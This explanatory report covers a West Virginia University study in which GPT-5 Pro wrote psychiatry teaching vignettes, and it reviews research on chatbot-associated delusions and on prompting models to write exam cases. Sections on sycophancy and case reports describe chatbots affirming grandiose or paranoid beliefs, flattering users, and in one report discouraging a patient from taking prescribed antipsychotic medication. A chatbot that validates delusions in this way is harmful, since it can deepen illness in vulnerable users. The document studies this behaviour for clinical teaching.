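# The West Virginia University Study of GPT-5 Pro as a Writer of Psychiatry Teaching Cases

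## What the researchers did and reported

Researchers at the West Virginia University (WVU) School of Medicine studied whether an AI system can write teaching material for future psychiatrists. They used GPT-5 Pro, a setting of OpenAI's GPT-5 model that uses extra computation on each answer, to write short fictional cases about patients who use chatbots for mental health support. Three psychiatrists then rated the cases. The cases scored high on language, diagnostic accuracy and educational value, but because of safety concerns, the team concluded that teachers should supervise any use of such cases in training.

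The study appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. WVU Today, the university's news service, described it on 4 August 2026 in *WVU study explores AI's role in training tomorrow's psychiatrists*, and the design details below come from that release, not from the journal article. The psychiatrists judged the cases by reading them, and WVU Today reported no trial in which students or residents worked through them. The main limitation is therefore that a high score for educational value shows that the cases looked useful to experienced teachers, but not how much trainees would learn from them.

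### Vignettes, residents and patients who seldom turn up

Medical teachers call a short written case of this kind a vignette. It sets out a patient's symptoms, history and behaviour, and the learner has to work out what is wrong and what to do. A vignette on chatbot use might describe a student of 20 who has hardly slept for two weeks, believes that a neighbour is tracking him, and discusses the neighbour with a chatbot every night. A few lines of the chat might follow, with the chatbot agreeing that the neighbour's behaviour is suspicious, and then a question about the most likely diagnosis. (That example is invented. WVU Today printed none of the real ones.)

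The WVU team meant its vignettes for medical students and residents. In the United States, psychiatrists usually spend four years in residency after medical school, treating patients under the supervision of senior doctors and attending classes. Residents learn a great deal from the patients who happen to come into the hospital, which works well for common illnesses but badly for rare or new ones. Wanhong Zheng, the psychiatrist who co-led the study, counted chatbot-related problems among the rare or new ones, since trainees can read about them in journals and the news but do not often see them in the clinic.

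Hospital records support Zheng's point. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients with delusions about AI and searched the centre's records to count them. They classed 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 as having "AI psychosis", according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The term is a media label, not a diagnosis, for psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) that clinicians link to chatbot use. At that rate of about one patient in 7,700, a resident who saw a thousand different patients would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of meeting even one case, though the odds would be better on a ward that admits people with acute psychosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis,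 said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that press stories had led him to expect a surge of such patients in his clinic, but he did not get one.

The Vanderbilt figure covers only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, according to the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. It would therefore leave out a depressed or anxious patient whose chatbot made matters worse. A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for any sign of harm from chatbots, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the team found 38 patients, or about one in 1,400, which is still few enough for a resident to miss.

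But the records may not show how common such cases are among patients. Doctors in the Danish hospitals did not routinely ask about chatbots, as PsyPost's *AI and mental health* pointed out, so the researchers could find only the patients who happened to mention them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that roughly 25% to 50% of respondents turned to chatbots for mental health in surveys of the general population in Germany and the UK and of chatbot users in the United States. Some patients also admit to using a chatbot but withhold what they told it, which *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, treats as part of a "disclosure gap" between patient and clinician.

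Some residents have therefore probably treated such a patient without knowing it. This strengthens the case for vignettes, since a written case can include the chat where the learner cannot overlook it. However, a vignette of this sort leaves out the work of discovering that the chat took place. Psychiatric Times' *Clinician Competence in the Age of Chatbots* recommends that training programmes teach this skill through role-play and interviewing courses in which trainees practise asking patients how they use AI.

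### From prompt to rating

Gangqing "Michael" Hu, the study's other co-leader, produced the cases by prompting, which means giving a model written instructions. Hu works outside psychiatry, as an associate professor of microbiology, immunology and cell biology. Zainab Iftikhar, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Brown University, explained in HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) that a prompt steers what the model produces from patterns it has already learned, without changing the model itself. WVU Today mentioned no special training of the model on psychiatric cases, so the study, as described, tested a commercial product with good instructions.

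Hu prompted GPT-5 Pro to write vignettes about patients who use chatbots for mental health support. Each was to include realistic exchanges with the chatbot, diagnostic details, and a multiple-choice question with explanations of the answers. The task is fairly demanding because the symptoms have to fit the diagnosis, the exchanges have to sound like a real chatbot talking to a person with those symptoms, and the question has to have one defensible answer supported by the case.

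Zheng said that the team wanted to cover the major psychiatric problems with a known connection to chatbot use. WVU Today listed the conditions as follows:

- schizophrenia spectrum disorder, the group of illnesses in which delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking are central
- anxiety spectrum disorders
- mood spectrum disorders, which include depression and bipolar disorder
- major depression and psychosis

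The last entry is unclear. Major depression is already a mood disorder, and psychosis is already central to schizophrenia, so the entry may mean depression with psychotic symptoms, which is a recognised condition. It may also be a loose way of naming two further topics. The difference matters a little for teaching, because psychotic depression is severe and carries a high risk of suicide, which a good vignette about it would address.

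Three members of WVU's Department of Behavioral Medicine and Psychiatry then evaluated the vignettes: Zheng himself, Dilip Chandran and Daniel Elswick. Elswick is the department's vice chair for education and its associate residency director, so at least one rater helps to run the kind of programme that would use the cases. The three looked at four domains:

| Domain | What WVU Today reported |
|---|---|
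| Language | High scores |
| Accuracy of diagnosis | High scores |
| Educational value (whether a case held enough information to benefit students) | High scores |
| Safety and ethics | No score; the evaluations pointed to a need for human oversight |

Mohammad Iqbal Nouyed, a postdoctoral fellow in Hu's department, helped with the data analysis and statistics.

WVU Today's wording for the last row doesn't establish that the score was low. It would fit a middling average or a good average with a few worrying cases. Zheng said the team still had concerns. He gave the example of a chatbot user with severe depressive symptoms, where the teachers want to see whether the case addresses the possibility of suicide or violence. The team's remedy was for faculty to lead the discussion of each case and follow it with a structured debriefing, a guided review of the learners' reasoning and decisions.

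The three raters were senior teachers of psychiatry, who are well qualified to judge whether a case is accurate and fit for a class. But all three work in the same department, one of them co-led the study, and WVU Today named no rater from outside. Psychiatrists elsewhere might have been stricter, or might have disagreed about what a safe case looks like.

How much weight the high scores can bear also depends on facts that are missing from WVU Today's account and from the press reports. None of them contains:

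- the number of vignettes, in total or for each condition
- the wording of the prompts
- the rating scale, the scores themselves, or how far the three raters agreed
- whether the team edited or threw out any of the model's drafts before the rating
- whether the raters also saw cases by human authors for comparison

The first and last of these gaps are the most serious. High scores would be a solid finding about the model if they came from two hundred vignettes, but only an encouraging anecdote if they came from six. And without human-written cases scored alongside the model's, a high score cannot show whether GPT-5 Pro wrote better or worse than the teachers who would otherwise write them.

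As a possible next step, Hu suggested collecting cases from medical journals and the news, looking for patterns in them, and using those patterns to guide the model. He also wanted more variation in the patients' age, medical history and existing conditions, because these affect how a clinician should interpret the chatbot's role in an illness. Both suggestions imply that the current vignettes draw more on the model's general knowledge than on a systematic study of real patients. Zheng thought the department could use the cases in its classroom teaching, and said this would fit the AI competency goal set by the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets requirements for US residency programmes.

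### What GPT-5 Pro is

WVU Today called the system "ChatGPT-5 Pro". ChatGPT is the product through which people use OpenAI's models, and GPT-5 Pro is one setting of a model within it. GPT-5 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as a family, with a fast model for most questions, a slower "thinking" model for harder ones, and an automatic router that sends each question to one or the other.

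GPT-5 Pro is the thinking model with more computation behind each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report on the models and their safety tests, describes it as a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". "Test time" is when a finished model answers a request, as opposed to when it is trained. The ordinary thinking model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. With parallel computation, a system typically works through several such chains at once and draws its final answer from them, which makes it more likely to avoid a mistake that any one chain might contain. For Hu's purposes, this means the Pro setting uses more computation when writing a case but adds no knowledge of psychiatry that the thinking model lacks.

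GPT-5 Pro's extra effort seems to improve its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that, on more than 1,000 work tasks, outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro's answers to those of the thinking model 67.8% of the time, and that GPT-5 Pro made 22% fewer major errors. These figures do not apply directly to psychiatric vignettes, which are a different task, but they suggest that a teacher who typed Hu's prompts into the free version of ChatGPT at the time might have got somewhat weaker cases than the WVU psychiatrists saw.

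OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for the Pro setting because it regarded the thinking model's results as a strong proxy. That is reasonable for what the evaluations measured, such as whether the model produces forbidden content or gives in to users who try to trick it. But the evaluations have little bearing on the WVU psychiatrists' worry, because a model can pass them all and still write a case about a severely depressed patient that never mentions suicide.

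OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models. GPT-5.2, which also has a Pro version, came out in December 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT 5.2*. OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-5's Instant and Thinking versions from ChatGPT in February 2026, half a year before WVU announced its results, and the company's newest frontier model is the one presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A teacher who tried the same exercise today would probably get cases at least as good in language and diagnosis. It is harder to say whether the safety concern would shrink too, because an omission can come from the prompt as easily as from the model, and WVU Today reported no repeat of the ratings with a newer model.

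### How the press retold it

GPT-5 Pro wrote the cases, and in each one a fictional patient talks to a fictional chatbot. The psychiatrists rated the cases as pieces of writing. They did not test how GPT-5 Pro or any other chatbot treats a patient. Some of the coverage confuses GPT-5 Pro's role in the study with that of the fictional chatbots, or with that of the chatbots real people talk to about their troubles.

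WV Explorer's *More people are using ChatGPT for mental health* correctly explains that the researchers asked whether AI can help train psychiatrists, but its headline also says that ChatGPT cannot replace a psychiatrist, which is a different question. WV Explorer also credited the study with recommending that physicians, not chatbots, evaluate a patient's immediate risk and decide on treatment. The advice is sensible, but WVU Today reported no such recommendation. The safeguards it described are for a classroom where a teacher leads the discussion of a fictional case. WV Explorer also says the researchers were most concerned about how patients interact with chatbots. Hu did warn that a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a patient's unusual beliefs could reinforce them, but he was talking about real chatbots and published case reports. The ratings of the vignettes neither support nor contradict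 his warning.

The university contributed to the confusion, because a hurried reporter could easily mistake the study described in its WVU Today article for a trial of chatbot therapy. The article ended with Zheng's advice that AI cannot replace professionals for people with mental problems, and with a call for more research before AI becomes standard "for mental health purposes", a phrase that could cover teaching, treatment or both.

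The news agency dpa-AFX stayed closer to the release, though it introduced the study as being about psychiatry education "and mental healthcare". It kept the advice on faculty supervision but left out the reason for it, which was Zheng's statement that the team still had safety concerns. My Buckhannon reprinted the university's text under the original headline, *WVU study explores AI’s role in training tomorrow’s psychiatrists*.

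## The clinical problem the cases are meant to teach

A psychiatrist who learns that a patient confides in a chatbot still has to work out how the chatbot relates to the illness. Hu told WVU Today that the chatbot may be contributing to the disease or amplifying symptoms. A trainee needs to consider at least two other possibilities, that the chat may only be where the symptoms appear or that the chatbot may be doing the patient some good.

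Chatbot use will come up often with young patients. In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% had in the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 63% of the users it surveyed, who were aged 12 to 21, had told nobody about it. Trainees therefore have to ask about chatbot use and know how to interpret it when a patient reports it.

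### Four relations between chatbot and illness

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) at Vanderbilt tried to classify the chatbot's role in each of their 28 cases of "AI psychosis". They called the chatbot a "catalyst" if it set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and an "amplifier" if it made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas. They found three catalysts and 18 amplifiers. In six other patients the AI had become the object of the delusion, and one patient fitted no category.

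These numbers are uncertain because the raters worked from doctors' notes, agreed on 83% of the patients, and used categories that nobody has validated clinically. But the finding that amplification was more common than contribution fits the patients' histories. Most were in their first episode of psychosis, but 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few were new to mental illness.

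The same records illustrate symptoms that are expressed through AI but not caused by it. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI, although their notes documented no chatbot use. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of the day, such as radio and television, and removing a chatbot would not help a patient who never used one. It may also do little for a heavy user whose chatbot use is a symptom. A patient with mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, may write to a chatbot for six hours a night because he is manic.

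Aarhus University reported that some patients in the Danish records used chatbots in possibly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation and anxiety by about a fifth. These small effects had faded three months later. According to the guide, such trials have usually compared chatbots with waiting lists or information material, not with expert therapists.

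The guide also contains a case that shows how hard the sorting can be. Ms A, a 27-year-old with an anxiety disorder, starts talking to a chatbot while she looks for a therapist. She finds it so empathic that she comes to depend on it through the day. She is sure that her self-awareness has improved, but her score on a standard anxiety questionnaire has risen from 6 to 16. The higher score could mean that the chatbot is making her worse. It could also mean that work is making her worse, and that she relies on the chatbot for that reason and would be worse still without it.

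### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

Psychiatrists worry most about chatbots amplifying a delusion, a false belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. The published cases mostly involve delusions and seldom hallucinations, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which is why some clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". A chatbot can do harm without creating the belief. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), many people have mildly delusional ideas, and whether these are clinically serious depends on how much they preoccupy and distress the person and how strongly the person believes them.

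The usual explanation is a loop in which a user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more convinced, looks less for evidence against it, and returns to the chat with a stronger version. Researchers call the chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the loop than for the earlier ones.

Transcripts show that patients state delusional beliefs to chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, whether he had "completed life". It replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment".

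There is also good evidence that chatbots validate users too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. That study covered everyday matters, and the main evidence on psychotic content is the *JAMA Psychiatry* test described below.

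The evidence for growing conviction comes from experiments on volunteers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed why this could happen even to a careful reasoner. In an illustrative case, a woman thinks two explanations are equally likely and tells a chatbot which one she favours. The chatbot gives her an example that is three times as probable under her favourite as under the rival. If she applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, her odds move from 1:1 to 3:1. After three such examples they reach 27:1, or about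 96% certainty. Her arithmetic is right, but she has treated the examples as independent evidence when the chatbot produced them to fit what she had said. Batista and Griffiths proved that, averaged over many such people, these exchanges bring beliefs no closer to the truth, although each person becomes more certain of the idea they started with.

They then tried it on 557 volunteers, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds with a chatbot to work out the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers were even. Among people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot did, yet the group's confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. A version told to praise the participants did no worse than the ordinary one (11.8% found the rule), so warmth may not have been what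 misled people. In the political experiments, too, a one-sided selection of facts made people more certain, while validation increased their enjoyment. A trainee who reads a patient's chat log should therefore look beyond the compliments and check which facts the chatbot supplied and which it left out.

Results from a number puzzle that took about five minutes may not apply to psychosis. *Technological folie à deux* argues that people with existing mental health conditions may be at greater risk, particularly where illness has changed how they update beliefs or has isolated them from others. (*Folie à deux* is the old name for a delusion that one person passes to another.) That is plausible, but illness could also lower the risk, because a belief that has stopped responding to evidence against it may not respond much to evidence for it either.

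The last step, in which the user makes less effort to find contrary evidence, has the weakest support. Participants in the political experiments preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, and they thought the disagreeable ones highly biased. But this preference doesn't show that they would stop listening to their families. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote afterwards that he had begun ignoring all advice from family, friends and doctors, and he turned down an antipsychotic drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot. However, people in a manic state often ignore advice even when they haven't used a chatbot.

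Long conversations probably matter too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the user and chatbot influence each other, and that the chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has endorsed a false idea, staying consistent means endorsing it again.

### The *JAMA Psychiatry* test

Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues tested how ChatGPT replies to psychotic content. According to the study's dataset, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), they wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly type. Each message reflected one of five kinds of symptom from a standard interview for psychosis risk: delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations or disorganised communication. For each, the team also wrote a control message of similar length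 and structure without the psychotic content.

On 28 and 29 August 2025 the team sent each of the 158 messages once to three versions of ChatGPT: the free version, GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had written each reply, rated all 474 replies as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). When the two ratings averaged to a half point, the team rounded down, which favoured the chatbot.

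All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. For the free version, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported 43-fold higher odds of a less appropriate rating, while Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, reported 26-fold. Both figures appear in the preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. The 26 (95% CI 12 to 54) is from an analysis of all three versions together, and the 43 (95% CI 18 to 113) is from an analysis of the free version alone. The confidence intervals overlap heavily. The odds were about 9 times higher for GPT-5 Auto in both analyses and 14 times higher for GPT-4o when it was analyzed alone. Jutla told Dolan that the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 was not statistically meaningful.

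"26 times more likely" is a loose way to put an odds ratio. If 5% of the replies to control messages had been poor, odds 26 times higher would mean that about 58% of the replies to psychotic messages were poor. That is roughly 12 times as many, and still very bad. (The 5% is an assumption, to show the arithmetic.)

The test does not separate validation, the failure that matters for the loop, from other failures. A reply could lose marks for agreeing with a delusion, but also for failing to recognise one, missing the urgency, or not pointing the person to help. The researchers plan to rate these separately in future studies. Until they do, the result shows that ChatGPT handled psychotic messages badly, but not how much of the problem was validation. No patients took part, so the study also did not measure how the replies would affect them.

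Jutla thinks the test may understate the problem, because it used single messages and chatbots tend to get worse over long conversations. 404 Media described a later study that ran conversations to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risk, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. All of these models have since had successors. A set of teaching cases in which every chatbot agrees effusively with the patient would therefore prepare residents for the chatbots of 2024 and 2025. Some patients now will have used a chatbot that pushed back, and the clinician will want to know whether they listened to it, argued with it or switched to another.

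### What case reports can show about cause

Shah and Morrin's report has about as strong evidence as a single case can offer. They had the transcript, an account from the patient's partner, their own examination and the patient's later reflections. These showed that the chatbot affirmed grandiose beliefs, played down the possibility of mania even after the patient had reached hospital, and discouraged him from taking the drug his doctors had prescribed. That is enough to show that such replies happen and that a patient may act on them.

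The case does not prove that the chatbot made him ill. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin with three other substances and had slept about five hours in total over six nights, and Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause. His recovery doesn't identify the cause either. The ward banned ChatGPT, but it also gave him an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets, and any of these changes, or simply the two weeks that passed, could have helped him recover.

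The same difficulty arises in other reports. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she came to hospital and included replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but she also arrived with a fever, a cold, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which would make any doctor look for a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His heavy chatbot use came later, while treatment was having little effect, so the chatbot can't have started the illness, though it might have helped prolong it.

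No single case can show what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use one, and to know whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. In the survey in HealthDay, young adults who had used a chatbot for mental health advice in the past month were 2.2 times as likely to have significant depressive symptoms, but depression may have led them to seek that advice. Timing across a whole hospital is also hard to interpret. Bergson and colleagues noted that 24 of their 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but said their design could not establish causation. By then, more people were using chatbots and more doctors were recording it, which could also explain the timing.

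*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that current evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Hu likewise told WVU Today that the chatbot's causal role is "still unclear". A teaching case should leave that question open. If the model answer to a vignette is that the chatbot caused the psychosis, residents will learn an unproven claim as fact.

### A worked example

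*The following case is invented.* Daniel, a 31-year-old who plans deliveries for a warehouse, comes to a clinic in mid-April with his sister. For six weeks he has believed that his employer hides messages to him in the delivery schedules. He sleeps four hours a night and spends most evenings pasting schedules into a chatbot, which has called the patterns "remarkable" and offered to keep a list of them. He says it is the only thing that calms him.

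A clinician could begin with the AWARE framework, which *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes for teaching this kind of interview. Its letters stand for what to ask about: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Nobody has yet validated the framework. The questions below cover similar topics but focus on the four relations.

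| Possible relation | Questions for Daniel | Answers that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot contributes | When did you first notice the messages? What had you and the chatbot been talking about before then? | The idea first came up in the chat, or he began losing sleep to the chatbot before he noticed any messages |
| It amplifies | How sure were you before you showed it the schedules, and how sure are you now? Who else have you asked? | He had a suspicion, which hardened as he chatted and stopped asking other people |
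| Symptoms only show there | What do you do with the schedules when you can't use the chatbot? | He decodes them on paper and is just as certain |
| It helps | What else do you use it for? Has it ever suggested that you see somebody? | It gets him through a bad evening, or it sent him to the clinic |

Daniel may remember events in an order that fits the belief, so the clinician asks to see the chat log and, with Daniel's permission, talks to his sister alone.

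Suppose that Daniel first noticed the messages in early March, after a row with his manager. According to the log, he first pasted in a schedule three weeks later, remarking that it was probably a coincidence. By April he was writing that the meaning was obvious, and he had stopped speaking to a colleague who laughed at the idea. During a weekend at his sister's without the chatbot, he still looked for codes, but he slept better and talked about other things. Amplification now looks most likely. Contribution isn't ruled out, because he may have been up late with the chatbot on other subjects before March, and the clinician should ask about that. The chatbot also once advised him to see a doctor about his sleep, so it may have done some good.

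Whatever the answers, Daniel needs an assessment for psychosis, including its physical causes and any danger to himself or others. The answers change the advice about the chatbot. If it is amplifying the belief, the clinician has a reason to seek Daniel's agreement to stop discussing the schedules with it, or to stop using it for a while, as Shah and Morrin's patient did. If he would be decoding schedules on paper anyway, a ban would achieve little, and Daniel might stop trusting the clinician.

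## How a language model writes a case and its exam question

A teacher writing an exam question usually decides first what students should be able to do, then invents a patient case that tests it. A language model can produce the patient, the chat, the question and the explanation together in about a minute. Each part can read well by itself but not fit the others, and many of the problems reviewers have found in generated cases are mismatches of this kind.

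Hu told WVU Today that the chatbot has a strong knowledge base and that the tricky part is interacting with it. Evidence on what goes wrong comes from studies of similar tasks, most of which used models older than GPT-5 Pro. Abidi, Almazan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-supported case-based learning in medical education*, found only 15 publications from 2023 to 2025 on generative AI in case-based medical teaching.

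### The objective and the prompt

"Students should know about chatbots and psychosis" is too vague to build a case on. "Students should be able to tell delusional disorder from schizophreniform disorder in a patient who uses a chatbot" works much better, because it names two diagnoses that the facts of the case have to separate. (In delusional disorder, the false belief is more or less the only symptom. Schizophreniform disorder is a schizophrenia-like illness of one to six months, with further symptoms such as voices or disordered speech.)

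The prompt then has to tell the model what a colleague would already know, such as who the students are and how hard the question should be. Chaudhari, Meaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations*, found that simpler prompts produced easy questions, poor wrong answers, and patients with no age, medical history or medication. Their final ten-part prompt specified the model's role, the learner, the difficulty, the source material and the contents of the stem (the text before the answer options), and asked for a reason for each answer.

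Suppose a teacher wants to turn Daniel, the invented delivery planner, into an exam case. A lazy prompt would be:

> Write a psychiatry case about a patient who uses a chatbot, with a multiple-choice question.

A more careful one, also invented, might be:

> Write a 250-word case that teaches third-year medical students to tell delusional disorder from schizophreniform disorder. The patient is 31 and plans deliveries. For six weeks he has believed that his employer hides messages in the schedules. Include these findings: he hears no voices, speaks clearly, still does his job, takes no drugs, and is tired because he sleeps badly. His first suspicion came three weeks before he mentioned it to a chatbot. Quote three short chatbot replies from different weeks. Do not name a diagnosis before the question. Ask for the most likely diagnosis and give four options of similar length. Each wrong option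 must be a diagnosis that would be correct if one or two facts changed. In the explanation, state those facts and cite only findings that appear in the case.

The lazy prompt leaves nearly every decision to the model. In the careful prompt, the learner's level determines what the question should test. A third-year student can reasonably be asked for the diagnosis first. For a resident, the teacher might give the diagnosis in the first line and ask what to advise Daniel about the chatbot. That case would need more detail on how he uses it.

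The required findings make one answer better than the rest. Without the tiredness, Daniel's four hours of sleep could point to mania, and without the line about voices and speech, a student couldn't rule out schizophreniform disorder. For each wrong option, the model also gives a fact that would make it right, so the teacher can check the option against that fact and catch faults more easily. If the model can't give one, the option is probably filler.

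Splitting the work into steps also seems to help. In *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education*, Zouakia, Logak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 24 exam stations. A station is a short staged consultation in which a student reads a vignette and usually talks to someone playing the patient from a script, while an examiner fills in a checklist. One set-up used a simple prompt, another added a 222-page reference book, and the third combined the book with a structured prompt that took the model from the skill to the vignette, the checklist and the script, each building on the last. Two experts, who didn't know which set-up had produced each station, put the stepwise version first in 14 of 16 rankings.

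With the simple prompt alone, GPT-4o chose a skill from the official list for all eight stations, but when it also had the book, it did so for none. A teacher who pastes a psychiatry textbook into the prompt may therefore get a worse case. The steps may not fully explain the third set-up's success, because its prompt also spelled out the exam rules, which the other two set-ups had only in a 67-page PDF.

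Good prompts take time to write. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (2026), Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues report spending 24 hours on a prompt that grew to 3,000 words. Using the prompt saved a median of 29 minutes per station, so they would need to write about 50 stations to make up for the 24 hours, before counting the time for corrections.

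### Patients out of a textbook

The model has to write a patient history with symptoms that fit the diagnosis and some of the awkward detail that real patients bring. GPT-4 was already good at the symptoms. Ozel, Emekli and Emekli (2025), in *Clinical Reasoning Skills in Psychiatric Education*, used it to write one case for each of 12 psychiatric diagnoses, and two psychiatrists rated each case. In 23 of the 24 ratings, they found the case typical of the disorder, with a suitable mental status examination (the clinician's description of the patient's appearance, mood, speech and thinking). In 20 of the 24, they found it challenging enough for medical students.

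The earlier study *Using ChatGPT in Psychiatry to Design Script Concordance Tests* (Hudon, Kiepura and colleagues, 2024) compared three tests written by GPT-3.5 with three written by experts. In a script concordance test, students read a short scenario with a possible diagnosis, then a new finding, and judge how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Teachers compare their answers with those of a panel of experts. The 102 psychiatrists and residents in Quebec who took part approved of the GPT-3.5 and expert scenarios about equally (67% and 66%) and could not reliably tell them apart.

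Their written comments were more critical. Of the 39 people who commented, 29 called the GPT-3.5 cases caricatured or stereotyped, while only two found the experts' cases too easy. The scores didn't show this, possibly because one yes-or-no item on the rating form gave a case a point for a typical presentation, which would have favored the textbook patients that the commenters disliked.

The prompt probably contributed. It named a diagnosis and asked for a vignette "according to DSM-5", the American manual that lists each disorder's symptoms, so it was reasonable to write a patient who matched the list. Hudon and colleagues suggested that more complex prompts might produce more nuanced cases.

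Two years later, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, tested something close to that suggestion. They invented 500 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and had 11 models, including GPT-5.4, write up each one from three prompts. The first prompt gave only basic facts such as age, job, severity and type of trauma. The second added statements of the kind real patients make about their symptoms. The third also included a formulation, which explains how the patient's memories, beliefs and habits keep the illness going. One woman, for example, is certain that the world is dangerous, so she checks for exits in offices and car parks.

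All three versions covered the formal criteria for PTSD well. But when given only the basic facts, the models tended to write the same story for everyone with the same type of trauma. A hundred clinicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, judged 22% of the barest vignettes to be human-written, compared with 49% of those with patient statements and 85% of those with the formulation. Passing for human writing does not make a vignette good for teaching, but the clinicians also rated the fullest version clearer and more relevant. Newer models still write stereotypes when the prompt gives them little to work with, and a teacher can do much to prevent this by including more detail.

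This supports Hu's proposal to look for patterns in published cases and use them to guide the model. Somebody would read the case reports and note, for each patient, what came first, whether drugs or lost sleep were involved, what the chatbot replied, and who noticed the problem. Those notes could become the required findings in a prompt. The published cases could also provide the variety Hu wants in age, medical history and existing conditions. A case modelled on the feverish girl in Aquilina's report, for example, would have to make students think of a physical illness first.

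It is easy to ask a model for varied cases, and *Crafting medical MCQs with generative AI*, a how-to guide, already recommended varying the patient's demographics and previous diseases. But the details of each case must be consistent. A new delusion in a 78-year-old raises the question of dementia or delirium, so an explanation written for a 25-year-old would be wrong. Oren and colleagues used a second model to catch implausible combinations, such as a widowed 19-year-old.

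Published cases are also a risky guide, because doctors prefer to write up striking patients and newspapers prefer them even more. A model that relies on these cases could replace the textbook stereotype with a newspaper one, in which a healthy person talks to a chatbot and becomes psychotic. Hospital records such as Vanderbilt's, where few patients fitted that story, would help correct this bias.

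### The chat inside the case

The closest evidence on dialogue comes from simulated consultations between doctors and patients. Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes*, had GPT-4o write 47 consultations in Japanese, each on a different illness, including depression and panic disorder. Three internists rated them 5.7 out of 7 on average, which meant they were useful but needed some revision.

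The physicians then looked for faults in the weaker dialogues. In some, the doctor based a diagnosis on tests that nobody had mentioned, or promised to cure an incurable disease. Some patients said they were anxious and the doctor didn't respond properly. None of the 47 dialogues covered the course of treatment, though the limit of 25 turns per speaker may explain that. Treatment began to appear when the researchers allowed 50 or 100 turns, but the dialogues became wordy and repetitive. For a vignette, a few short extracts from different weeks would probably work better than one long transcript, and they would let students see whether a belief became more fixed over time.

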